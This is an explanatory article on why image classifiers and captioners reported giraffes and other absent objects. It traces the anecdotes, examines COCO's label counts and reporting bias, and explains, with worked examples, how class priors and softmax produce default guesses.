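# Why image classifiers mistake unfamiliar scenes for familiar training categories: the giraffe bias

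## What is the giraffe bias, and how does a classifier choose a label?

The giraffe bias is a reported tendency of some image-recognition programs, mostly in the late 2010s, to identify giraffes in pictures that contain none. People who tried the programs shared these mistakes as a joke, which later became a standard example of how learning from photographs can go wrong. The popular explanation is that the programs' training photographs included too many giraffes, so the programs labeled anything hard to make out as a giraffe.

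These programs are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels people gave to a collection of photographs. The simplest program of this kind is an image classifier, which assigns an image one or more labels from a fixed list called its label set. Other programs write a sentence about the image or answer questions about it, and the giraffe stories don't distinguish between these types of program.

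### Where the story comes from

The idea of a giraffe bias goes back largely to Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who has blogged about neural networks since 2016, according to Scientific American. In March 2018 she wrote on her blog, AI Weirdness, about the computer vision service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which returns a caption and a set of tags for each picture a customer sends. Her post was mainly about how the service kept reporting sheep on empty green hillsides. She mentioned giraffes only near the end, in brackets. The service labelled goats in trees as birds, or possibly giraffes, and she explained that Azure was "somewhat notorious for seeing giraffes everywhere due to a rumored overabundance of giraffes" in its original dataset. She was repeating a reputation and a rumour, and gave neither a count of false giraffes nor a source for the rumour. Nautilus reprinted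 the post within the week as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018).

The reputation had some basis. Mark Seifert, managing editor of the comics news site Bleeding Cool, wanted to tag pictures automatically and tried Microsoft's service on film stills and comic books. He published the results in *Microsoft AI Strikes Again*, which is undated but later than the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016. The captions for the stills were right or nearly right, but a copy of *Flash Comics* no. 1 got "A couple of giraffes that are next to a book". This was one of eleven captions that Seifert printed, and the other wrong ones included vegetables, a bicycle and some men riding on a refrigerator. He also admitted to cherry-picking, and many of the results he left out were variations on "A picture of a book". The sample shows that the service sometimes produced giraffes, but not that it produced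 them more often than refrigerators, and people tend to repeat stories about mistakes like the giraffes.

By autumn 2018 the rumour had reached print in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Seeing spots*. The magazine's art director had found a picture of orange cranes tagged "giraffes", and the writer looked for a reason. The writer guessed that the tag came from a 2016 partnership between Microsoft and the Wild Nature Institute, a conservation group. According to Microsoft, researchers on that project photograph thousands of giraffes and tell them apart by their spots. The magazine offered no evidence that those photographs were used to train Microsoft's general service, and a project to build a dedicated giraffe detector gives no reason to use them that way. The writer also tested the service on a picture of port cranes in Gothenburg, and it found no giraffes. One picture isn't enough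 to settle the question, but most people who repeated the story hadn't tested even one.

Shane's other well-known test, which she described on AI Weirdness in June 2018, used Visual Chatbot, an online demonstration by academic researchers that answers typed questions about any image. She gave it pictures of rocks and one of a stick lying on dirt, and it described animals. For the stick, it answered "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow". She attributed this to its training pictures, most of which had a subject such as a person or a bird, and said it might never have been trained on a picture of just rocks. She also tried asking the chatbot how it had reached its answers, but its replies were unreliable. It answered no to "Do bunnies fly?" but yes to "can bunnies fly?", and yes to nearly every question of the form "Do X have Y?", including ones about spaceships. When it could not supply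 a colour, it said the photograph was black and white, even if the photograph was in colour.

Shane's book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) brought the example to a wider public, but retellings conflated two explanations. The reviewer for Chemistry World gave the familiar explanation that giraffes are overrepresented in image collections because anyone who sees a giraffe takes a picture of it. Shane gave another in an interview with Business101 that autumn. A program had learned from questions that people had asked and answered about photographs, and nobody had ever asked "How many giraffes are there?" about a photograph without giraffes. The answer "zero" never occurred, so the program always gave a larger number. This error doesn't require a surplus of giraffe photographs, and would occur even with ten giraffes in the collection if people asked only about giraffes they could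 see. The blog Balloon Juice, summarising the book, then attributed the giraffe-counting to Azure and gave a third explanation, that the numbers were high because the training data lacked pictures with a single giraffe.

In 2020, Shane called giraffes "a bit of a running joke in machine learning" in Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*. She said the label tended to pop out "when the algorithm really didn't know". In 2023, she called giraffes a "cautionary meme" in *AI vs a giraffe with no spots*, an AI Weirdness post about a spotless calf in a Tennessee zoo, and attributed the false reports of giraffes especially to early algorithms.

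### Has anyone measured it?

All of these are informal reports without error rates. Measuring an error rate would require running a program on pictures without giraffes, counting the giraffes it reported, and doing the same for other animals. No such test of Azure has turned up, nor has any statement by Microsoft about giraffes. The nearest thing to an official comment is a general disclaimer in CaptionBot, a Microsoft demonstration built on the same vision service. Its introduction included the words "I am still learning, so sometimes I get things wrong", as quoted in Softpedia's *Redmond launches bot to caption photos online* (2016).

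Researchers have systematically tested related questions. In a thesis on Azure's English and Spanish captions for photographs of plants, Martínez Gutiérrez combined human and automatic scoring and concluded that the technology did not yet seem mature enough for the job. This supports the general complaint about the service but is not evidence about the giraffe bias.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ROME*, ran a larger test on Azure and four research captioners. They took 226 photographs, erased one or two objects from them with software that fills the gap with plausible background, and compared the captions before and after. A pair of captions was suspect if the second named a kind of object that the first lacked, or if it still named a kind of object after the only one had been erased. In one case they removed a vase from a group of vases in a stone window, and a captioner called VinVL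 changed "vases" to "balls". The method reported 9,121 errors across the five systems from 9,250 pairs of pictures, with 86 to 92 per cent of the reported errors being real.

The test caught many errors, but it compares captions only with each other, not with the picture. If a captioner reported an absent giraffe both before and after the erasure, the pair of captions would break neither rule, and the test would miss the error.

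In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) checked captions against labels of what each picture contained. They used COCO (Microsoft's Common Objects in Context), a widely used set of labelled and captioned photographs. They gave the name "object hallucination", which is still used, to the error of reporting an object that is not in the image. They found that the captioners with the best scores on the standard measures of caption quality did not always hallucinate less. So by the year of Shane's posts there was measured evidence that captioners report objects that aren't there, but the claim that they were especially prone to reporting giraffes remains anecdotal.

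### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for the strength of red, green and blue. The first layers of the network combine neighbouring numbers into measures of small patterns, such as edges or patches of one colour. Later layers combine those into measures of larger patterns, like blotchy fur or a long upright shape against the sky. These measures are the image's features. Training produces them without anyone writing them by hand, and it keeps any pattern that helps predict the labels, whether or not a person would think it relevant.

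The last layer turns features into scores. For each label it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products, and the total is that label's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of label i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the labels in the label set. Take a classifier with only three labels, giraffe, horse and bicycle, and a photograph for which their logits are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1.11, which add up to 10.14. Dividing each by that total gives 0.73 for giraffe, 0.16 for horse and 0.11 for bicycle, and the classifier outputs "giraffe".

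Softmax always divides a total probability of one among the available labels. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so adding ten to all three logits leaves them unchanged. The exponential magnifies these gaps, so if the logit for giraffe is 1.5 higher than the logit for horse, giraffe's probability is about four and a half times as large.

The top probability, 0.73 here, is called the classifier's confidence. The term can mislead, because it suggests a considered judgement of how likely the answer is to be right. Sample outputs from the University of Toronto include a right and a wrong answer given with similar confidence by a program that answers questions about photographs in one word. When asked what was in a field with trees on a sunny day, the program correctly answered "giraffes" with a probability of 0.95. When asked what was standing and grazing on dry land, it answered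 "horses" with a slightly higher probability, 0.96. The animals were cows, which the program had given a probability of less than 0.01.

The weights come from training, which starts with arbitrary weights, runs labelled photographs through the network and scores each result with a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. If the photograph in the example shows a giraffe, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.32. If it shows a bicycle, the loss is about 2.22. The Toronto program's answer about the cows would give a loss of roughly 4.8. Confident wrong answers therefore produce a large loss, but only on photographs in the training set, where somebody has supplied the correct label.

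After each batch of photographs, the procedure adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The size of the change to each logit depends on the label's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. For a real giraffe in the three-label example, the differences are −0.27 for giraffe, 0.16 for horse and 0.11 for bicycle. Each logit changes in the direction opposite to the sign of its difference, so the giraffe logit goes up and the other two go down. After enough photographs, the changes largely cancel out and training stops. The procedure never checks whether "none of these" would have been the better answer, unless the designers have put such a label on the list and collected photographs for it.

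### Classifiers, taggers and captioners

Softmax forces a choice, which suits a classifier that must return exactly one label, but much of the software in the giraffe stories doesn't work that way. Microsoft's *Computer Vision API (v3.0)* page describes a service that both sorts images into categories and describes them in complete English sentences, and Microsoft's *Making apps more human* advertises one that can "identify and tag more than 300 elements". "Azure reported a giraffe" can therefore mean that either a tag or a sentence was wrong, and the two errors can have different causes.

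A tagger decides on each label separately. It usually converts each logit to a probability with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and returns every label whose probability passes a threshold. Logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.52, which add up to more than two, and with a threshold of 0.5 the picture gets all three tags. A tagger can also return nothing. With logits of −2.0, −3.0 and −3.5, every probability is below 0.13 and no tag appears, whereas softmax would give the first label a confidence of 0.63. A single-label classifier may therefore return a false giraffe only because the other labels scored even lower. When a tagger returns one, the giraffe score was high enough by itself, either because something in the picture resembled the giraffes in the training photographs or because training had left the giraffe score high for pictures in general.

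Yu and colleagues describe modern captioners as first encoding the image as one or more lists of features, then turning those into a sequence of words from a vocabulary. At each position, the captioner typically applies softmax to scores for the whole vocabulary, and those scores depend on the words already written as well as the image. Seifert's comic book may be an example of this effect. Once the caption had begun "A couple of", a plural noun had to follow, and common patterns in English captions could have influenced the choice of noun as much as the picture did. Rohrbach and colleagues found that, among the captioners they studied, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors that came from language patterns.

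Programs that answer questions about images add a third ingredient, the question. *VQA* (2015), which proposed this task and called it visual question answering, defines it as giving an accurate answer in natural language to a question about an image. The wording of a question can reveal its answer. Goyal (2017) argued that patterns in language are often easier to learn than anything in the picture, and that the resulting programs ignore the image while appearing to understand it. The remedy was to collect pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, so that the wording alone is no longer enough. Shane's giraffe-counting program fits this diagnosis well. The words "how many giraffes" had always gone with a number above zero, so the program gave such a number regardless of what the photograph showed.

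### Familiar and unfamiliar images

A system's training distribution is the mix of images and labels, in their proportions, from which its training data came. If Shane was right, nearly every picture in Visual Chatbot's training distribution had a subject. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that the training distribution contains rarely or never. Shane's images of rocks and a stick were out-of-distribution, though a person would find nothing odd about them. Images of giraffes in zoos may be common in the training distribution, even though most people see giraffes far less often than sticks.

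*Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*, a paper from Microsoft Research, lists out-of-domain data, which is much the same problem, among the challenges its captioning system had to meet. Seifert encountered the problem as a user. He remarked that film stills were "more or less in familiar territory" for the service. The giraffes, the vegetables and the refrigerator appeared when he moved on to drawn covers.

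## Were there too many giraffes in the training data?

The rumour as Shane first told it was about Microsoft's Azure, and nobody outside Microsoft can check it because there is no known public copy of the photographs Microsoft trained the service on. It is easier to check for Visual Chatbot, which Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, built from conversations about COCO photographs. Anyone can download COCO and count the giraffes in it.

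COCO is at best an example of how a large image collection of that period came to contain giraffes, and how many it contained. Several of its creators worked at Microsoft, and the company paid for the labelling, but that doesn't show that Microsoft trained Azure on COCO. The commercial service may have used many other pictures.

### Counting COCO's giraffes

Datasets like COCO come in parts called splits, one for training programs and others for checking them. COCO's 2017 training split has 118,287 photographs.

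| Label | Photographs with at least one | Share of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 64,115 | 54% |
| Giraffe | 2,546 | 2.2% |
| Cow | 1,968 | 1.7% |
| Sheep | 1,529 | 1.3% |

Giraffe ranks 49th among the 80 labelled categories in this release, and fifth among the ten animals. Dataset Ninja, a site that profiles public datasets, also gets 54 per cent when it counts people across the training and validation photographs together. Das and colleagues used COCO's 2014 release, but according to Voxel51's guide to the dataset, *COCO-2017*, the two releases contain the same images, divided differently. The proportions in Visual Chatbot's training data should therefore be close to these.

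In one sense the numbers support the rumour. The world has vastly more cows and sheep than giraffes, yet COCO has 29 per cent more photographs with a giraffe than with a cow, and two-thirds more than with a sheep. If a collection of "common objects" is supposed to reflect everyday life, it has far too many giraffes.

Giraffe is not a common label in COCO. Lin, Maire and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in *Microsoft COCO*, counted an average of 3.5 categories per photograph, out of 91. An average category would therefore appear in about 4 per cent of the photographs, and giraffes appear in roughly half that. In her interview with Penumbric, Shane imagined the program reasoning "I've seen lots of giraffes, so maybe this is a giraffe". COCO does contain lots of giraffes, but it has about 25 times as many photographs of people, so falling back on frequent labels doesn't fully explain why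 the running joke is about giraffes.

The counts are consistent with a weaker version of the rumour. Suppose a picture shows a blurry animal on grass, and people, cars and furniture have already been ruled out. About two in five of the photographs of giraffes, cows and sheep are of giraffes, so giraffe would be the best guess among those three animals, even though it would be a terrible guess for COCO as a whole.

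### How they got there

COCO contains so many giraffes partly because its creators chose giraffe as a category. They collected 272 candidates from earlier datasets, a list of frequently used words, and children aged four to eight, whom they asked to name every object they could see. They then scored each candidate from 1 to 5 based on how common it was, how useful it would be in practice, and how much it differed from the others. Giraffe ranked 109th, below squirrel and fish, which were both left off the final list.

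Besides considering the votes, Lin and colleagues kept groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture balanced in size, and they included all twenty categories of an older dataset, PASCAL VOC, so that people could compare results. Six of COCO's ten animals came from PASCAL VOC: birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep. COCO added elephants, bears, zebras and giraffes, all large wild animals that most people are more likely to see in a zoo than in daily life.

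Lin and colleagues also dropped categories for which they had trouble finding more than 5,000 instances, where an instance is one individual object and a photograph can contain several. Photographers' habits probably affected which categories met this threshold. The pictures came from Flickr, where amateurs share their photographs, and the Chemistry World reviewer's explanation was that anyone who sees a giraffe takes a picture of it. The 2014 release of COCO provides some indirect evidence for this, since it included giraffes but left out blenders and hair brushes because there were too few instances. Hardly anybody uploads pictures of hair brushes, even though far more people have a hair brush to hand than a giraffe.

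This is still an inference, because Lin and colleagues didn't compare how often people see things with how often they photograph them. The number of giraffes in COCO also depends on how hard the collectors looked for them. They downloaded at most five photographs taken by the same person within a short time, which limited how much a single safari could skew the collection.

The way Lin and colleagues searched for images also mattered. A search for "dog" tends to return what they call an iconic image, with one large dog in the middle of the frame. They wanted scenes with several objects, so they searched for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", or for an object together with one of 40 kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a beach. When a category rarely appeared alongside others, they searched for it by itself and had workers remove the iconic pictures. The paper doesn't list these categories,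 but giraffes may well have been among them, since they seldom appear in photographs with household objects such as toasters, and the 40 scenes include neither a zoo nor a savannah.

Collecting photographs by searching for particular objects makes the numbers of common and rare objects more even. Lin and colleagues compare COCO with SUN, an earlier dataset whose creators collected photographs by type of scene and then labelled whatever was there. SUN contained 20,213 walls, 7,971 chairs and only 179 aeroplanes. COCO's creators set out to avoid this imbalance, because a program can't learn much about aeroplanes from so few examples. A faithful sample of what people see in a week might contain no giraffes, and a program trained on it would never learn to recognise one. COCO's creators therefore intended it to have more giraffes than a faithful sample would, and any dataset meant to cover unusual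 things will have a similar surplus.

### Photographs with nothing in them

Searching for pictures of objects rarely turns up a picture with no objects in it. Shane suggested in *The Visual Chatbot* (AI Weirdness, 2018) that the chatbot might never have been trained on an image of just rocks. The COCO files allow a rough test of this.

Dataset Ninja counts 41,739 photographs without labels in the 2017 release. Of these, 40,670 are in the test split, which has no public labels, so their missing labels don't show that the scenes are empty. The remaining 1,069 are 0.9 per cent of the 123,287 photographs in the training and validation splits.

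Even this figure is probably too high for scenes that a person would call empty. COCO labels only things that have clear boundaries and are on its list, so a photograph of a squirrel or a guitar would count as unlabelled, as would one of bare rock. The figure could be too low if workers had marked objects in empty scenes, but later stages of labelling removed false reports. Eight workers looked for objects in each photograph, and Lin and colleagues estimated that together they found over 99 per cent of the object categories present, so few of the 1,069 are unlabelled because workers missed a listed object.

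Shane's guess was therefore nearly right. The chatbot's training data may have included a few pictures of rocks, but they would have been very rare. COCO has more than twice as many photographs with a giraffe as photographs with no labelled object. The shortage of empty scenes explains better than the surplus of giraffes why a program reports an animal where there is only a stick. It doesn't explain why the animal should be a giraffe, and in Shane's example it was a bird.

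### What people mention

The counts so far have been of labels, which workers added by checking each photograph against a list. Captioning programs learn from sentences, and people who write a sentence about a photograph leave out most of what it shows. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) studied this tendency, known as reporting bias, in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*. In one of their examples, two street photographs each show a bicycle. One caption describes a woman standing next to a bicycle, while the other describes people walking in the rain and leaves the bicycle out. In another pair, the writer calls a Vespa yellow, but nobody mentions the color of the yellow bananas, because bananas are usually yellow.

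COCO has both captions and labels for the same photographs, so Misra and colleagues could measure how often people fail to mention each of 73 kinds of object when it is present. People mentioned the most neglected kind only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the objects left out were small or medium-sized in the picture.

A program that learns from such captions will learn the omissions too. Misra and colleagues' remedy was to split the prediction in two. One part of their network estimates whether a thing is visible, and the other estimates whether a person would mention it. If I is the image, z is 1 when the thing is visible and 0 when it isn't, and y is 1 when a person mentions it and 0 when they don't, then the probability of a mention is

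P(y = 1 | I) = P(y = 1 | z = 1, I) × P(z = 1 | I) + P(y = 1 | z = 0, I) × P(z = 0 | I)

If a bicycle is visible in a street scene with probability 0.9, and people mention such bicycles 30 per cent of the time and never mention absent ones, the probability of a mention is 0.27. An ordinary program trained on captions estimates only this combined probability, so it would probably leave the bicycle out. A program that separately estimates whether a bicycle is there and whether people would mention it can report that one is very likely present but usually goes unmentioned.

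Misra and colleagues trained their network on the captions of about 80,000 COCO photographs, then tested it against the full object labels, which they had not used in training. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when photographs that contain an object rank above those that don't. An existing method scored 63.7, their version 66.8, and a program trained on the full labels 76.3. Their version closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two, so the omissions in captions are regular enough for a program to learn some of the pattern without labels that show what is missing.

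This bears on giraffes only indirectly. Misra and colleagues studied things that people leave out, which would make a program report too little rather than too much. Such omissions could make giraffes overrepresented only relative to objects that people mention less often. A giraffe is large and unusual, so people probably mention it whenever they describe a photograph of one. If people mention nearly every giraffe but only half the instances of some other object, then two categories with equal numbers of labels will differ by about a factor of two in the captions. So giraffe may be a more prominent word in COCO's captions than its rank of 49th among the labels suggests, though Misra and colleagues don't give a figure for giraffes.

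People also rarely mention in a caption what a photograph lacks. A copy of COCO on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes a photograph of sheep on grass with five captions. Four mention sheep, the fifth mentions animals, and all five describe the land as a field, a pasture, a plain or a green landscape. Someone captioning a photograph of an empty field would describe the field and wouldn't think to add that it had no sheep. That caption would at least give the program an example of grass without an animal, but COCO has few such photographs.

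### What people ask

Programs that answer questions about photographs also learn from what people choose to ask. The workers who wrote the questions for the first VQA dataset were looking at the photographs and, as in Shane's giraffe-counting story, mostly asked about things they could see. This made some answers much more common than others. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016), which proposed pairing similar photographs, reports how well a program could score by exploiting this. For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest scored 87 per cent. The answer "2" was right for 39 per cent of questions that began "How many", and "tennis" for 41 per cent of those that began "What sport is".

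Over all the questions, a program that always gave the most common answer, "yes", scored 27 per cent. A neural network given the question but no image scored 48 per cent, and the best program that Goyal and colleagues tested, which was also given the image, scored 60 per cent. Shortcuts that don't use the image could therefore account for most of the best program's score.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the same programs on the paired photographs, where one question has two different answers, the best program's accuracy fell to 54 per cent and that of the program given no images fell to 41. Some of the programs' earlier accuracy evidently came from patterns in the questions rather than from the images. Both could still do much better than chance because, for 22 per cent of the questions, workers couldn't find a suitable second photograph among the 24 similar ones they were offered.

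It's not clear that the pairing would have fixed Shane's giraffe-counting program. Goyal and colleagues told workers to choose a second photograph for which the question still made sense, which meant that anything the question took for granted had to be true. For "What is the woman doing?", the photograph had to include a woman. A worker might reasonably have thought that "How many giraffes are there?" likewise required a photograph with giraffes. The program would then have learned to tell two giraffes from three without ever being trained on a photograph for which the answer was none.

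Das and colleagues tried to remove the bias by changing how the data was collected. For VisDial, the dataset behind Visual Chatbot, they paired workers in an online chat. One worker saw a COCO photograph and its caption, while the other saw only the caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene better. Because the questioner couldn't see the picture, many of the questions were about things that weren't there. Among the answers containing "yes" or "no", 46.96 per cent were "yes", compared with 61.40 per cent in VQA. Workers also gave answers such as "I can't tell", which are rare in datasets where everyone can see the picture.

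This makes it harder to blame VisDial for the chatbot's errors. Shane found that it answered "yes" to nearly every question of the form "Do X have Y?", but a program that had only learned the more frequent answer would have said "no". Her story about counting giraffes also fits VQA better than VisDial.

But answers that are balanced overall can still be lopsided for particular questions. Goyal and colleagues note that in VQA, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98 per cent of the time, and the answer to those beginning "Is the man standing" was "no" 69 per cent of the time. A program can answer most such questions correctly from the first few words.

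The captions in VisDial could introduce this kind of bias. According to Das and colleagues, people generally began by asking about the things the caption named. Given a caption about an elephant walking away from a pool, one worker asked "Is there only 1 elephant?" Someone who read a caption about giraffes would naturally ask how many there were, but a caption about a kitchen wouldn't prompt that question. So even though people couldn't see the photograph, they could still have asked about giraffes mostly when it contained some. Das and colleagues don't break the answers down by animal, but the dataset is public, so someone could count them.

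The researchers measured how much their own programs depended on the image. Each program had to rank 100 possible answers to a question, one of which was the answer a person had given. The design they used for the chatbot ranked the person's answer first 42.3 per cent of the time with the image and 40.4 per cent without it. That is a small difference for a program meant to talk about pictures, but the version without the image still had the conversation so far and the caption, which a person had written while looking at the photograph. A simpler program with only the question scored 39.8 per cent.

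Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) went further in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* by dropping the image, the caption and the conversation all at once. They used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936. They first turned each question and answer into a list of 300 numbers by averaging the numbers that represented its words. The method then found combinations of the question numbers and of the answer numbers that rose and fell together as closely as possible. To answer a new question, it ranked the 100 candidate answers by how well they matched the question on those combinations. Training took about two seconds.

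Measured by the average rank of the person's answer, this statistical method did nearly as well as the neural networks in Massiceti and colleagues' comparison, which averaged between 14 and 17. It put that answer in the top ten 58 per cent of the time, clearly worse than the networks' 68 to 72 per cent. The comparison also favoured the statistical method because it covered only networks that had learned to compose answers. Das and colleagues had already trained a network to choose between listed answers, which is closer to what the statistical method does, and its average rank was about 5.5.

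On the other hand, some of the method's apparent mistakes were reasonable answers. A person had answered "No" to the question "Does she have long hair?" The method ranked that answer 41st and ranked "No, it is short hair" first. So neither kind of score is a good guide to how many questions a program can answer without seeing the image, though it can evidently answer many.

Massiceti and colleagues also asked the online demonstrations of VisDial and their own earlier program, FlipDial, about things that weren't in the picture. The photograph showed a man and a woman sitting on a street in front of a mural. When asked how old the baby was, a program answered "About 2 years old", and when asked how many cows there were, it answered "Three". They blame the training data, in which questions nearly always relate to the picture, so a program doesn't learn to reject those that don't. They printed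 only four such answers and give no error rate, but the answer about cows seems to be the closest anyone has come to documenting Shane's giraffe-counting. COCO has fewer photographs of cows than of giraffes, yet the program still reported cows when asked how many there were.

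## How does a skewed training set produce a default guess?

Giraffes are far more common in COCO than in everyday life, which can make a program report giraffes that aren't there when a picture is ambiguous. If the program could always tell a giraffe from a tree, the extra photographs would do no harm. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, shows how much they matter when it can't.

### Priors and evidence

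How likely a label is depends partly on its class prior, which is how often the label occurs before anyone has looked at the picture. It also depends on the evidence, meaning how often the features in this picture turn up in pictures with that label. For two labels A and B and an image x, Bayes' rule gives

ln [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + ln [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

The left-hand side is the log odds of A against B. The first term on the right is the log ratio of the priors, and the second is the log ratio of the likelihoods. When a picture is about as likely under either label, the second term is close to zero and the log odds depend almost entirely on the priors.

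A trained classifier's logits contain the same sum of evidence from the picture and a contribution from the label counts. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is exp(z_A − z_B), so the gap between two logits is the classifier's estimate of the log odds. The network outputs only the total, so the two parts can't be separated by looking at a logit.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of trees and grass without people, of which 900 contain a giraffe and 100 contain no animal. Some of the photographs show a tall, blotchy patch that could be a neck or a tree trunk in broken shade. The patch appears in 10 per cent of the giraffe photographs and 30 per cent of the empty ones, so it favours "no animal" by 3 to 1. Suppose also that only one in 1,000 real scenes of trees and grass without people contains a giraffe.

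| Invented counts | With a giraffe | With no animal |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs of this kind of scene | 900 | 100 |
| Training photographs with the patch | 90 | 30 |
| A million such scenes in the real world | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Real scenes with the patch | 100 | 299,700 |

Of the 120 training photographs with the patch, 90 contain a giraffe, so the model gives "giraffe" a probability of 75 per cent. In log odds, the prior contributes ln 9, or 2.20, and the evidence subtracts ln 3, or 1.10. The remaining 1.10 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 for a giraffe, even though the evidence counts against one. This probability is correct for the training photographs, but in the real world only 100 of 299,800 scenes with the patch contain a giraffe, or about 0.03 per cent. The model's estimate is therefore more than 2,000 times too high, even though it weights the evidence correctly.

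The cross-entropy loss leads training to 0.75. Suppose the network can't tell the 120 photographs apart and gives them all the same probability q of a giraffe. The average loss is then −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 if q is 0.5 and 0.65 if q is 0.9, and its minimum is 0.56, at q = 0.75. Training would therefore push a network that output 0.5 back up to 0.75.

### The best answer without looking

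In the extreme case the picture supplies no usable evidence at all. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, define the optimal constant solution as the single prediction that minimises the average training loss if the model must ignore its input. For N training photographs with labels yₙ and a loss L, it is the prediction p that minimises

(1/N) Σₙ L(p, yₙ)

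Training with cross-entropy loss changes each label's logit according to the label's predicted probability minus its target. If the classifier makes the same prediction for every photograph, these differences average pᵢ − fᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of label i and fᵢ is the share of training photographs with that label. The changes cancel only when pᵢ equals fᵢ for every label, so the optimal constant solution is the list of label frequencies. The most frequent label therefore becomes the default guess.

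Kang and colleagues point out that a classifier that falls back on this solution never abstains, because "I don't know" is never the correct label of a training photograph. They also found that the outputs of many networks drift towards the optimal constant solution as images become less like the training data.

For a tagger, the same argument applies to each label separately. A tagger trained on COCO that ignored the image would give "person" a probability of 54 per cent and "giraffe" 2 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, it would tag every picture "person" and nothing else, so overall label frequency can't explain the mistaken "giraffe" tags.

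### Frequency within a type of scene

Suppose a program can recognise that a scene has trees, grass and no people, but can't make out anything else. The derivation then applies only to that type of scene, and the best answer is the label frequencies among training photographs of that type. In the invented example, this gives "giraffe" a probability of 0.9, even if giraffes made up 2 per cent of the whole collection.

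This account also fits the anecdotes better than overall frequency does. A program that relied on overall frequency would make the same default guess for every unclear picture. In Shane's tests, the wrong answers changed with the setting, from sheep on hillsides to birds or giraffes in trees, and most were animals that people might well photograph there. The anecdotes are evidence against a single default, but there are too few to establish a pattern.

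Testing this idea on COCO would require counting how many photographs of trees and grass without people contain a giraffe and how many contain no animal. No published count has turned up, so the scene-level explanation is an inference. Trees and grass aren't among COCO's 80 categories, but caption writers mention them, which would allow at least a rough count.

The available counts are consistent with a ratio like 9 to 1. If half of COCO's 2,546 training photographs with a giraffe show this type of scene, the ratio requires only about 140 photographs of such scenes without an animal. COCO has at most about a thousand photographs with no labelled object, and many of those could show something else. But photographs of a park bench or a parked car on grass have a labelled object and still count as "no animal", so if COCO has many of them, the true ratio could be far below 9 to 1. Giraffe must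 also be a more likely guess than cow or sheep, which are just as likely to be standing on grass.

### Exaggerated frequencies

The derivation so far assumes that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that models can exaggerate them, an effect they called bias amplification. They studied gender in two photograph collections, COCO and imSitu, the second of which labels each activity and who or what takes part in it. For each activity, they calculated the share of participants who were women, first in the training labels and then in a trained model's predictions for new photographs from the same source. For cooking, the share rose from about 66 per cent in the training labels to 84 per cent in the predictions.

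COCO's categories don't distinguish men from women, so Zhao and colleagues took the gender from the captions and looked at which of 66 kinds of object appeared with men or women. The share of the more common gender rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and by 8.1 points for objects that already appeared with one gender more than 70 per cent of the time. For activities in imSitu, the increases were 5.0 and 7.2 points. The effect appeared in only about two-thirds of the objects and slightly less than half of the activities.

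A classifier can overuse a common label even when its probabilities are accurate. In the giraffe example, the model gives each of the 120 unclear photographs a 0.75 probability of containing a giraffe, which is exactly right for the training data. But if it outputs only the most likely label, it labels all 120 as giraffes, when only 90 contain one. Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a classifier optimised purely for accuracy learns to always choose the more common of two labels.

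Their remedy adjusts the predictions for a whole set of photographs together to keep the gender ratio for each activity or object close to that in the training data. This removed 47.5 per cent of the amplification on COCO's test photographs and 40.5 per cent on imSitu's, and hardly affected accuracy. For giraffes, it would at best bring the 120 reports back down to 90, and the mismatch between the training photographs and the world would remain.

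### Frequencies in web-scale data

Many newer systems learn from collections far larger than COCO, with hundreds of millions of pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP, an influential design, has two networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts them until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a giraffe" for each label, and the program picks the caption whose numbers best match the picture's. People call this zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled photographs for the task.

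The term "zero-shot" suggests that a model can recognise things it has never encountered. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, checked this by counting how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training collections. They counted a concept only when it appeared in both the caption and the picture, using a tagging program to check the pictures. They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

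Performance on a concept rose in a roughly straight line as its frequency in the training data rose exponentially. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds a certain number of points, gaining that many again requires going to 10,000. The trend held after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pictures that most resembled the test pictures, so near-copies don't explain it. In all five collections, a few concepts were very common and a great many were rare. Largely the same concepts were common in each, even though people had assembled the collections in different ways. The skew therefore seems to come from what people put on the web, and careful selection by one team won't easily remove it.

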